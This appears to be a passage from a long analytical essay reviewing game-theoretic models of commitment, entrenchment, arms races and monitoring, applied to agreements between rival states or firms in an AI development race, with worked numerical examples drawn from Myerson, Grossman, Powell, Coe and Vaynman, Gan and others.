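In Weingast's model, citizens have to impose limits on a ruler who would prefer to have none. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that someone competing for power should want to be accountable to supporters. A contender needs captains, who fight in return for promised pay. But a contender who wins can keep the money, and captains who expect this won't fight.

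In Myerson's worked example, an island's leader collects 90 a year (treating the model's unit of time as a year), and a new challenger arrives every five years on average. If each side has 30 captains, each captain must be paid 2.5 a year to make fighting worthwhile, so the leader owes them 75 of the 90. By Myerson's formulas, the remaining 15 a year is worth 100 to the leader over all future years. Keeping all 90 a year until the next challenger arrives is worth 360.

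The threat to withhold support next time is therefore much too weak. Myerson uses the term "weak court" for a group of captains who can make only this threat. A leader with a weak court cannot recruit anybody against a rival who has more than about 16 captains. A strong court can bring the leader down immediately, so the leader gains nothing by cheating. This makes the leader's promises believable and lets the leader raise the full 30.

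An absolute leader, whose captains cannot communicate with one another, does worse than either. Such a leader cannot raise a force against more than about 12 captains, because each captain has to worry that the leader has secretly stopped paying others and will be too weak to win the next battle. A court solves this by letting the captains communicate. They can believe one another's complaints, even though only the leader and the captain concerned know whether a payment arrived, because a captain who is being paid would lose his pay by making a false accusation.

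This last feature is attractive for an agreement that nobody can easily verify. But Myerson's leader bargains with its supporters, and the rivals it defeats get nothing. A technological leader that depends on allies or suppliers might give them the means to punish it for cheating them. That protects the follower only if these allies or suppliers object to exploitation, or if the leader needs the follower too. Otherwise it could leave the follower worse off, because the leader could credibly promise its allies a share of what it takes.

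### What fighting would bring and what rules can offer

In *Constitution or Conflict?* (2002), the economist Herschel Grossman asks when any constitution could settle a given dispute between two parties. His model is the closest to a technological rivalry because it has only two parties. They disagree repeatedly over some issue. Under a constitution, they hold regular contests, such as elections, and the winner decides the issue until the next one. If either party refuses to go along, they settle the dispute by fighting from then on. For technological rivals, the equivalent of fighting would be unrestrained competition, with or without a war.

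Let *Q* be party A's chance of winning a fight. Let *a* and *b* be the costs of fighting to A and B, each as a fraction of what is at stake for that party. If the winner of a contest can take everything, a self-enforcing constitution exists when the discount factor δ is at least as large as all three of these numbers:

*Q* − *a*,  1 − *Q* − *b*,  1 − *a* − *b*

If the constitution may also limit what the winner takes, the three numbers become:

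(*Q* − *a*) / (*Q* + *b*),  (1 − *Q* − *b*) / (1 − *Q* + *a*),  (1 − *a* − *b*) / (1 + *a* + *b*)

In this second set, the third number always lies between the first two, so only the larger of those two matters.

| A's chance of winning a fight | Cost of fighting to each side, as a share of the stakes | Discount factor needed if the winner takes all | Discount factor needed with limits on the winner |
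|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 30% | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Limits make the loser more willing to accept defeat but give the winner more reason to take more than its due. Grossman finds that the benefit outweighs the harm because a loser who rebels suffers from the conflict immediately, while a winner who oversteps suffers only from the next round. In these examples, limits help much less when A is clearly stronger, because it is then hard to get A to accept losing a contest when it would probably win a fight.

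The terms also have to reflect what each party expects from fighting. With a discount factor of 0.9, costs of 10 percent and no limits on the winner, A must on average get between 44 and 56 percent of what is in dispute if it would win half of all fights. If it would win 80 percent of them, it must get between 78 and 89 percent, so no division works in both cases.

Grossman assumes that the parties agree on *Q*, but they may not if they cannot verify relative strength. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 80 percent and B puts A's chance at 50. A will insist on at least 78 percent and B will concede at most 56, so they fight, although some agreement would leave both better off. With these costs, a winner-take-all constitution can survive a gap of up to 10 percentage points between the two estimates of A's chance. For rivals of roughly equal strength, suitable limits on the winner raise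 this modestly, to almost 15 points.

Greater losses from fighting do much more. If each side would lose the equivalent of 30 percent of the stakes, A will accept 56 percent even if it is the optimist in this example, and B will concede up to 78 percent. They could settle anywhere in between without finding out who was right. So two rivals who cannot compare their strength may still agree if both expect heavy losses from a breakdown. A technology that made a quick and nearly bloodless victory seem likely would remove this margin for error.

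Grossman also uses the model to explain why no new compromise prevented the American Civil War. The loss of the sectional balance explains why the old bargain collapsed, but politicians had been finding new compromises for seventy years, and several more were on offer in 1860. He argues that the dispute had become too important relative to the expected cost of war. Northern workers wanted free farms in the West, while the slave economy was booming and slaveholders wanted room to expand.

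Slaveholders also doubted that any new limit would hold. They looked to the West Indies, where Britain had abolished slavery with compensation in 1833. Grossman cites the historian Robert Fogel, who says Britain broke its assurances to the planters as soon as they lost their political power. Grossman adds that both sides underestimated how destructive the war would be, and wonders whether they could have reached a settlement if they had known.

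Germany's Weimar Constitution carefully limited what the winner of an election could do. In Grossman's reading, the Nazis wanted a dictatorship so badly, and expected to win a conflict so easily, that no such limits could have held them. The election of March 1933 gave them and their allies only a slim majority, so they detained opposition deputies and lined the parliament's aisles with storm troopers to push through the law that made Hitler dictator.

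Both cases fit the model, but they are a weak test of it. Grossman infers how much each side cared partly from the fact that they fought and partly from historians' accounts of their motives. With no independent measure of the stakes, almost any breakdown would fit the model.

### States that limit their own power

In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) applies constitutional reasoning to countries that have just won a major war. Such a country could dominate the others or withdraw. After 1945, the United States instead helped create NATO, the United Nations and the Bretton Woods financial institutions, all of which put some limits on its use of power. Ikenberry says that constitutional orders "limit the returns to power". States can accept losing under such an order because the winner cannot use its victory to gain a permanent advantage.

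The leading state gives up some immediate gains, and weaker states accept rules that will keep favoring it after its power declines. In return, the weaker states get some protection against domination and abandonment. Ikenberry acknowledges that this is puzzling, since states that expect the leader to decline might gain by waiting for a better deal. He also argues that democracies can bind themselves more convincingly than other states.

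Ikenberry expects such bargains to be easier when power is more unequal, because the leader has more to offer and the others have more to fear. In Grossman's model, however, a big advantage for one side can make agreement impossible. The two views are easier to reconcile if the leader expects its advantage to shrink. The political scientist Henry Nau quotes Ikenberry as saying that the leading state is "sitting on a declining power base", which gives it a reason to lock in favorable terms while it can. This is close to the insurance argument, and it would not apply to a technological leader that expected to pull further ahead.

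Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, doubts that institutions can bind a powerful state, because the state either controls the institution or is too strong for it to restrain. Schweller thinks America's allies stayed loyal after the Cold War because they trusted American intentions. If so, a follower that cannot judge the leader's intentions would gain little from joining an institution with it.

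Robert Jervis takes a middle position in *Institutionalized Disagreement*, his exchange of letters with Nau and Schweller. He agrees that institutions will not stop a major power once its leaders have decided to break the rules, but argues that they can shape beforehand what it wants and is able to do. Germany has no nuclear weapons, for instance, partly because NATO met many of West Germany's needs for security and status. Jervis also notes that the British, German and American armed forces neglected chemical weapons between the world wars, which made these weapons less attractive to their leaders in World War II. For technological rivals, shaping aims and capabilities in advance seems more likely to work than a promise alone. If the leading state had never prepared to coerce its rival, it would need time to do so, and the rival might notice.

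Ikenberry's evidence is strongest for allies. The United States restrained itself mainly toward Western Europe and Japan, which shared an enemy with it for over forty years. His closest case to a rival is the Soviet Union, which accepted a united Germany inside NATO. He argues that Western institutions had reassured Soviet leaders that the West was less likely to take advantage of them, although by then they arguably had few alternatives. The settlements he studies also follow major wars, which show fairly clearly who is strongest. Two rivals in a technology race may never find that out so clearly.

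### When there are only two rivals

Without citizen B in Weingast's game, a clear limit can't help A gather enough force to depose the sovereign. It can still prevent misunderstandings between a technological leader and a single follower, because the leader knows what will provoke a response and the follower has less reason to treat every ambiguous move as a violation. But if the follower's response was too weak to deter the leader, a clear limit won't make it strong enough.

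Other countries might take B's place, especially if the leader depends on them for materials, equipment or markets. They would have the same doubts as B. A country has reason to help the follower if it expects the leader to turn on it next, but reason to stand aside if it shares in the benefits of the lead. Relying on outside help also makes proof more important, because the follower may have to convince other countries before they act, and they may suspect it of exaggerating.

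Rules that lower the stakes transfer better to agreements about a technological lead. Grossman's model needs only two parties, and the winner keeps to its limits because the loser can make conflict damaging. A follower could also have something like the South's veto in the Senate if it controlled an input that the leader needed. This veto would work without outside help, but only until the leader found a substitute.

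In Grossman's model, winning a constitutional contest, such as an election, leaves *Q* unchanged, so the winner is no more likely to prevail in a later fight. He suggests letting *Q* depend on past results as an extension. This is the normal case for technological rivals, because getting ahead is likely to improve a party's chances in a conflict as well as give it more to decide. Terms that both sides could accept at the outset may then be too generous to the follower a few years later, and the leader would have good reason to demand new ones.

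## The case that a party pulling ahead will not keep its word

A party that is growing stronger can't convincingly promise not to use its future strength, because once it can get better terms it will want them, and nobody can hold it to the old ones. Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that this commitment problem can lead two rational states to war. The declining state may do better to fight while it still has a good chance of winning than to accept a promise that the rising state will later break.

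This can happen even when neither side is mistaken about the other. War destroys things, so some peaceful settlement always exists that both would prefer. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that this is true even when only one side can have the thing in dispute. The two could draw lots for it, with the same odds of winning as in a war, and avoid the destruction. But the loser would have no reason to accept the result.

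In a technology race, the leader is the rising party if its lead is widening. The follower might attack or sabotage the leader's projects before the gap grows too large, or it might refuse to restrain itself, so an agreement that both would have liked can fail before either has broken it.

### How large and fast a shift has to be

Powell states the problem as a condition on how far power shifts in one period. Two parties divide benefits worth 1 per period. Party 1 is rising and party 2 is declining. Let *M*₁ and *M*₂ be what each can expect to secure by fighting now, counted over all future periods, and let *M*₁′ be what party 1 will be able to secure by fighting next period. *T* is the total value of the benefits, which is 1/(1 − δ) for a discount factor δ. The parties will fight if

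δ*M*₁′ − *M*₁ > *T* − (*M*₁ + *M*₂)

The left side measures how much party 1's prospects in a fight improve from one period to the next. The right side is what the two parties together save by not fighting.

The condition follows from the limit on what party 1 can credibly offer. Party 2 will hold off only if it expects at least *M*₂. Party 1 can let it have everything this period, but from next period on party 1 will fight rather than accept less than *M*₁′, so party 2 can't count on more than what is left over. The most party 1 can credibly offer is therefore 1 + δ(*T* − *M*₁′). If this is less than *M*₂, party 2 attacks, and rearranging that inequality gives Powell's condition.

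Suppose, with invented numbers, that the discount factor is 0.9, so *T* is 10, and that a war destroys 20 percent of everything. Party 1 has a 30 percent chance of winning now and a 70 percent chance from next period on. Then *M*₁ is 2.4, and *M*₂ and *M*₁′ are both 5.6. The left side is 2.64 and the right side is 2, so they fight. Party 1's best credible offer is worth only 4.96 to party 2, which can get 5.6 by attacking. If party 1's chance of winning rose to only 60 percent, the left side would be 1.92 and they could stay at peace.

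The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose party 1's chance still rises from 30 to 70 percent, but in four steps of 10 points. Party 2 can then take everything for four periods and 0.44 in each period after that, which is worth about 6.3 in total. It prefers this to fighting, and party 1 is willing to wait because its position keeps improving.

For very patient parties, the condition becomes Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the rise in party 1's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction that war destroys. With *d* at 0.2, such parties can tolerate a sudden rise of up to 25 percentage points. With a discount factor of 0.9, the limit in the example above is about 31 points. So patience makes restraint harder to sustain here, though it helped when leads changed hands. The more patient the declining party is, the more weight it gives to the long period in which it will be weak.

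Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, derives a general version of the condition and shows that the same mechanism appears in studies of political transitions, prolonged civil war and preventive war, and in de Figueiredo's account of insulation.

An advantage to striking first creates the same difficulty even if neither side is growing stronger. A party that bargains gives its rival the chance to attack first, which shifts power toward the rival. Suppose each of two equal, patient rivals would win 65 percent of the wars it started and 35 percent of those the other started. If war destroys 20 percent of what is at stake, Powell's condition holds and they fight.

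Concessions can also shift power, for instance if a follower demands access to advanced chips in exchange for peace. Fearon finds that a state will keep making small concessions without fighting as long as each one changes the balance only slightly. War becomes a danger when a concession would change the balance abruptly, such as giving up a mountain pass or, perhaps, a technical secret that lets a rival catch up overnight. Powell calculates that if war destroys 20 percent, it would take a jump of about 25 percentage points in the balance to guarantee a fight.

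Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, describe large and rapid economic shifts as exceedingly rare. But *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, argues that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of preemptive war over advanced AI. The argument is fairly convincing if AI would change military power within months. If AI's effects take decades to spread through armies and industries, Powell's condition probably fails and the rivals have time to adjust their terms. Experiments give some idea of whether people behave as Powell's model predicts.

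### When one victory improves every later position

The future can make fighting attractive even when power isn't already shifting. In 2000 the economists Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas analyzed rivals who would strengthen their future position by winning now. The more these rivals care about the future, the more they may want to fight now.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two equal rivals share 10 units per period. Each gets 5, spends 2 on arms and keeps 3. If they fight, each can expect 1.5 in the period of the war. After that, the winner gets all 10 each period and no longer needs arms, while the loser gets nothing. Since each is equally likely to win, each expects an average of 5 per period after the war. Fighting therefore leaves each side 1.5 worse off in the first period but, on average, 2 better off in every later one. They will fight if their discount factor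 is above about 0.43, so only fairly impatient rivals would settle.

Powell quotes President Eisenhower weighing a similar choice in 1953. Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States to war or into some form of dictatorship. If so, he wrote, the government would have to consider starting a war at the most favorable moment. He never started one, but an agreement that both sides can maintain only through permanent and expensive vigilance could produce the same temptation.

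A government may also want to fight because victory would help it stay in power. Powell considers a faction that controls a state and has this incentive. Suppose it has a 50 percent chance of keeping power in peacetime and a 90 percent chance after a victory, and whichever faction holds power must give the other 20 percent of the state's resources. If the state has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and war destroys 20 percent of the disputed resources, the ruling faction will accept no less than 71 percent of them in a settlement. The other state will concede at most 68 percent, so they fight. A government that cared about its whole country would settle for 48 percent. The rulers of a state with a technological lead might likewise exploit that lead because doing so helped them at home, even if their country would be better off under restraint.

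### If exploitation makes the lead permanent

Entrenchment is the most serious problem for a self-enforcing agreement. In the earlier example, restraint gives the leader 6 and the follower 4 in each period, while exploitation gives them 8 and 0. Suppose that exploitation also stops turnover, so that the leader gets 8 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, exploitation is then worth 80 to the leader. Restraint is worth 60 to a leader that is sure to stay ahead, and 52.2 if the turnover probability is 0.2.

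A leader gains more from permanent exploitation than from restraint, however patient it is. Permanent exploitation is worth 8/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor, and restraint is worth at most 6/(1 − δ). The difference is at least 20 when δ is 0.9 and at least 200 when δ is 0.99. The threat of losing the lead doesn't make restraint more attractive, because a leader that expects to fall behind gets less from restraint and so has even more to gain by making sure it stays ahead.

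A leader may break the agreement even if its attempt to entrench itself will probably fail. Suppose the turnover probability is 0.2 and a leader that breaks the agreement has one chance to entrench itself. If it fails, both sides go back to exploiting each other whenever they lead, which is worth 48.7 to the present leader. The leader will try if its chance of success is more than about 11 percent. If whoever leads can try again in every later period, a chance of about 5 percent per attempt is enough.

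A follower that expects the leader to entrench itself has very little to lose, because it would get nothing in any period after that. It would prefer almost any war it had some hope of winning. Even a war that it had a one-in-five chance of winning, and that destroyed half of everything, would be worth 10 to the follower. The prospect of entrenchment therefore undermines restraint on both sides.

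More generous terms can't solve the problem if the lead would otherwise change hands. Even if restraint gave all 10 units to whoever was ahead, it would be worth only about 61 to the present leader at a turnover probability of 0.2, well short of 80. The follower could secure restraint only if the leader would stay ahead anyway, by accepting 2 units per period and letting the leader have 8.

So an agreement has to prevent the leader from entrenching itself above all else. It could keep the gap small, ensure that the follower can always recover, or put something the leader values out of its reach in advance, for example in escrow. An agreement that restricted trade terms or military pressure but let the leader make its position permanent would protect the follower only until the leader was ready to entrench itself.

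### Whether the leader endangers itself

The calculation so far assumes that a leader can seize permanent dominance without risking its own survival. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that racing to build artificial superintelligence would be extremely dangerous even for the winner. The paper accepts for the sake of argument that the first state to build a superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. But a nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack data centers and chip factories before the project was finished. The builder might also lose control of a system powerful enough to defeat any army. Even if the builder kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overthrow their own country's democracy.

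From this, Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each wants to hold back as long as the other does. Their illustrative payoffs, read to fit this description, give each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. This is why they think even quite imperfect verification could support an agreement.

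This result depends mostly on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, a state would need to be at least 50 percent confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If it were more than 10, the state would race whatever it expected its rival to do, and the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a state races despite the danger. The United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead, and would stop only if an agreement brought the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 percent.

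Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study from the research organization RAND, leave open whether racing is worth the risk. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In their model, one of two countries will develop it. The country that gets there first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates its program, both suffer a cost *c* from the added danger. A country that doesn't accelerate while its rival does will still come first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

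(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

If *c* is larger than the left side, each country prefers to hold back when the other does, much as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium, so each country still has to convince the other that it will hold back.

This condition shows how a limit on exploitation could help slow a race. Suppose *x* is 0.25. If the winner gets 8 and the loser almost nothing, the countries will race unless the shared cost is at least about 2. If the winner gets 6 and the loser 4, a shared cost of just over 0.5 is enough to make mutual caution stable. But this works only if the countries believe that the winner would leave the loser with 4. If they expect it to entrench itself instead, they have as much reason to race as they would without the limit.

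Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. If AGI is very unlikely to arrive in any one round, caution can last as long as both countries do better in the meantime when both are cautious than when both race, because each can punish a breach by accelerating permanently. If AGI could arrive in the next round, the prize for coming first counts for more, and there may be no later round in which to punish a breach. An agreement could therefore work for years and then fail shortly before AGI arrives, when it matters most.

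Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, find more reason for optimism when the danger grows as a race goes on. In their model, two firms choose how fast to improve their technology, while safety improves at a fixed speed *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. While the more advanced firm is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

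They summarize the danger of racing as an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing just as unattractive as the changing risk actually does. The outcome depends on where it falls:

| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α | Either racing or pacing |
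| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing, but not racing under all circumstances |

Pacing here means keeping development in step with safety. In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, which puts the two cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. With an effective hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth about 16 percent more to each firm than racing. But a firm that slows down alone may do worse, because its rival may keep racing.

In the pacing equilibrium, a leader close to the safety threshold slows down and lets its rival catch up, because it would rather share the market than risk a disaster. Patience made entrenchment more tempting, but it makes pacing easier to sustain, or at least no harder. A patient firm gives more weight to the higher risks it would reach later in the race.

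The conclusion reverses if the hazard is too low, or if the leader's technology is already so far ahead of safety that it would lose more by waiting than by continuing. In the middle range, hidden progress can also break the agreement, because a firm may gain a lasting lead before its rival sees anything to punish. The model also assumes that disaster hits both firms equally and that neither can stop the other from developing its technology. A leader that could protect itself from the disaster, or shut its rival out for good, would have much less reason to slow down.

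That last assumption points to a weakness in using any of these models to predict how a leader will treat its follower. They concern the danger of developing the technology, and much of that danger may be over by the time a leader has a powerful system under control. Danger can deter entrenchment only if it comes from exploitation itself, for instance because the follower can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

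The risk of ruin would also have to be large to deter a leader from trying to entrench itself. In the 6/4 example with a turnover probability of 0.2, suppose an attempt at entrenchment either succeeds or leaves the leader with nothing. A leader that cares only about its average payoff will hold back if the chance of ruin is above about 35 percent. If it values each payoff at its square root, as in the earlier example of risk aversion, a 20 percent chance is enough. Governments that put survival first would presumably hold back at an even lower risk, unless they thought that restraint also threatened their survival.

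### Whether a decisive advantage is attainable

Advocates of racing tend to assume that a large enough lead in AI would be decisive. Katzke and Futerman quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects states with superintelligence to have "complete dominance" over those without it. They also cite Amodei's 2024 proposal that a coalition of democracies use AI to achieve robust military superiority.

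Katzke and Futerman set out two conditions that would have to hold. Military capability would have to leap ahead suddenly, as it did with nuclear weapons, and the new systems would have to defeat existing deterrents, above all an enemy's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. They assume these conditions to criticize the case for racing, and don't claim either will be met.

They think a decisive advantage is much less likely if progress is gradual. The losing states would see it coming and could steal the leader's research or attack its facilities. The benefits would also tend to spread across borders, as those of earlier general-purpose technologies did, so a state could stay competitive without being at the frontier.

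The argument about the spread of technology seems stronger than the one about interference. In Powell's model, a declining party may never have a good moment to fight if its rival rises slowly. In the example where party 1's chance of winning grew by 10 points per period, party 2 always did better by taking what it could and waiting, even if party 1's chance kept rising to 100 percent. A slow rise can be peaceful and still leave one party at the other's mercy. Uncertainty about relative strength would make this more likely, since a follower that can't tell how far behind it is may wait too long.

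The speed of progress therefore affects the risk of war and the risk of domination differently. A sudden leap gives the follower a reason to attack before it happens and gives the leader a chance to make its lead permanent. Gradual progress removes much of the reason to attack, but it protects the follower from domination only if the technology spreads or the leader stops short of making its lead permanent.

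Even if a decisive advantage is impossible, a leader could still make smaller gains permanent. It may prefer a modest but guaranteed payoff to restraint, like a governing group that insulates its program against later reversal. Lasting control of a supply that the follower needs might provide such a payoff. An agreement that ruled out only total domination would not prevent the leader from taking that control.

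## The case that restraint needs monitoring

A follower can stop a leader from entrenching itself only if it learns of the attempt while it can still respond. Arms control theorists start from this problem and argue that rivals don't have to know who is stronger if each can check what the other is doing and has time to act on a violation.

Monitoring does not have to catch every violation. Gan cites a 1989 US government assessment of how to verify limits on nuclear weapons, which treated collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered and having countermeasures ready in time as separate tasks. The other side may suffer no harm from discovering a minor breach late, but a major breach may be ruinous even if it is discovered immediately.

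A follower will usually notice open coercion without inspectors, so monitoring restraint mostly means watching for a leader's preparations, such as secret research that would soon make resistance hopeless.

### Why inspections can make agreement harder

States spent $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, about 2.2 percent of world output, although agreements to spend less could have left them better off. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, doesn't fully account for why states so seldom make such agreements. A government can't easily prove how strong or determined it is, but if it is complying, it can let inspectors into its factories and bases to show that it has built no forbidden missiles.

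In their model, one state could arm and the other watches it. Trying to arm costs *k* per period and succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, the other state detects it with probability τ. Let *D* be how much better off the first state would be if armed than if caught and punished, and let *S* be the total that the two states gain from having an agreement. With discount factor δ, they can sustain one if

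δλ*D* − *k* ≤ δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S*

The left side is the expected gain from trying to arm. The right side is the largest reward the agreement can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that the attempt becomes known, either because it succeeds or because the other state detects it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that δ is 0.9, *k* is 0.2, *D* is 5 and *S* is 1. If an attempt to arm has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in each period, a detection probability of about 20 percent is enough. If the chance of success doubles to 20 percent and nothing else changes, the required detection probability rises to about 72 percent. Spies and satellites alone might achieve the lower probability, but the higher one would probably require inspectors.

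Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections had no side effects, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. Under perfect monitoring, a state that cheats gains nothing it couldn't have had without an agreement, because its rival immediately knows it is arming and responds as it would have anyway. Until one of them cheats, both save the cost of an arms race.

But inspectors learn more than whether the other side is complying. A visit to check that a base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack the base. If the monitoring side learns too much, it may prefer to use that knowledge rather than keep the agreement. Suppose an agreement needs a 70 percent chance of detecting a violation, but any access that raised the chance above 50 percent would also make an attack attractive. No level of access would then satisfy both sides.

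Inspections of conduct usually reveal something about strength as well, so rivals cannot easily check conduct while leaving relative strength unknown. A state that wants to hide its strength will resist inspections for that reason alone.

The severity of the problem depends on what the agreement limits. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons, since ships are large and look nothing like civilian goods. AI has something in common with both. The largest data centers are hard to hide, but the same chips can serve civilian and military purposes, and inspectors would have to enter buildings that contain a country's most valuable technical secrets.

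### Three arms races

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so the British Admiralty saw no need for inspections to count them. Limits on aircraft were harder to verify because factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. France wanted inspections before it would accept limits on land and air forces. Britain refused, partly because inspections could have shown France that British stocks of war material were dangerously low, giving it reason to doubt Britain's guarantee of help against a German attack. Fear of revealing weakness can therefore block inspections even between friendly countries.

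During the Cold War, talks on freezing nuclear arsenals failed in 1964, but similar talks later produced SALT I. Coe and Vaynman credit spy satellites, which made it possible to count missile silos without anyone's permission. Mobile intermediate-range missiles were small enough to escape detection by satellite. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then realized that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either. In 1987, the two sides agreed on inspections with access to far fewer sites. At one missile plant, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

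Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the offices of the security service that hid weapons work and protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

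Coe and Vaynman calculate that these three rivalries account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the problem matters even if it is less common elsewhere. The Iraqi case is probably extreme, since few governments have such good reason to think inspectors are helping plan a coup.

The 1987 agreement also shows that the severity of the trade-off is partly a matter of judgment. Soviet leaders had come to think that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The role of judgment is encouraging for negotiators, but it makes the theory harder to test, because officials who don't want an agreement can always describe the risks of inspection as severe and may find them mild once they change their minds.

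### How much monitoring a pause in AI would need

Gan also asks how long a country has to respond to a breakout, and uses a model to test proposals such as Plan A, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends in *AI 2040*. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. As Gan summarizes the plan, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume in 2040. During the pause they declare their computing hardware, inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and all training runs take place in audited facilities.

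Each country in Gan's model either pauses or secretly advances, with these payoffs:

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and its rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

Gan derives the payoffs from assumed values. Survival is worth 1, and full control over the outcome is worth another 4, which the two countries share equally unless only one develops the technology. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither develops it, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Developing it subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Each country therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause, while a country that develops the technology alone gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

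Let *m* be the rate at which monitoring would uncover a secret program, in findings per month, and let *w* be the response window in months. The chance of a finding within the window is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). After a finding, the other country restarts its own program, because racing is worth more to it than waiting. The country that broke the agreement then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. A breakout doesn't pay if

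3.2 × *e*^(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − *e*^(−*mw*)) ≤ 2.5

This requires *mw* to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. With a 12-month window, *m* has to be at least 0.032. At that rate, a secret program would go undiscovered for about 31 months on average.

Both countries must also be willing to accept the monitoring, which lowers each one's payoff by 27*m*. Mutual restraint gives each country 1.5 more than a race, so neither will agree to an *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Dividing 0.383 by this maximum gives a minimum response window of 6.89 months. With a shorter window, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout would lower each country's payoff by more than restraint raises it.

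Deterrence in this sense gives little protection. With a 12-month window and the minimum monitoring, a country that tried to break out would succeed 68 percent of the time. It holds back only because the 32 percent chance that its payoff falls from 2.5 to 1.0 offsets the 68 percent chance that it rises to 3.2.

Even if both countries spent their whole gain from cooperation on monitoring, a breakout would still succeed about 51 percent of the time. Deterrence therefore depends on the rival's payoffs being roughly those in the model. If the rival valued an unanswered breakout at 4 instead of 3.2, with the other payoffs unchanged, no amount of monitoring that the countries would pay for could deter it.

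The cost of 27 is also an assumption. It covers only the resources used for monitoring, which Coe and Vaynman think are usually trivial compared with the cost of arming. Gan leaves out the harm from exposing secrets, which they consider the real obstacle, so a realistic total could be lower or higher than 27.

### Why the agreement runs out of time

In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind the leader when both pause. Catching up in secret would take it 12 months. At first, 81 percent of its progress comes from picking up the leader's methods, but there is less to pick up as the gap closes. While both countries comply, neither's capabilities change, so the visible gap stays the same. But each keeps installing chips, doubling its computing power every six months, so the later a secret program starts, the faster it moves.

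| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings needed per month | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The agreement holds only while the last column stays above 1.0, the value of a race. At month 18.9 the follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months, and after that the two countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. This happens even though neither has violated the agreement and the leader appears to be as far ahead as on the first day. The danger here comes from a growing ability to shift power quickly, whereas in Powell's model the shift itself breaks the agreement.

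A fixed standard for inspections would fail in the same way. A promise to detect any secret program within ten months would be good enough at the start, but a year later the follower would already have caught up by the time inspectors detected its program.

The date when cooperation ends depends heavily on practical details. If the leader needs two months to restart its research after a finding, cooperation ends at month 10.9. Doubling the cost of monitoring rules out an agreement from the start, while halving it lets cooperation last until month 31.8, when too little of the 36-month pause would remain for a secret program to catch up. If the agreement also required the follower to match the leader's safety research, cooperation would last until month 25.5, because the pause would be safer and therefore worth more.

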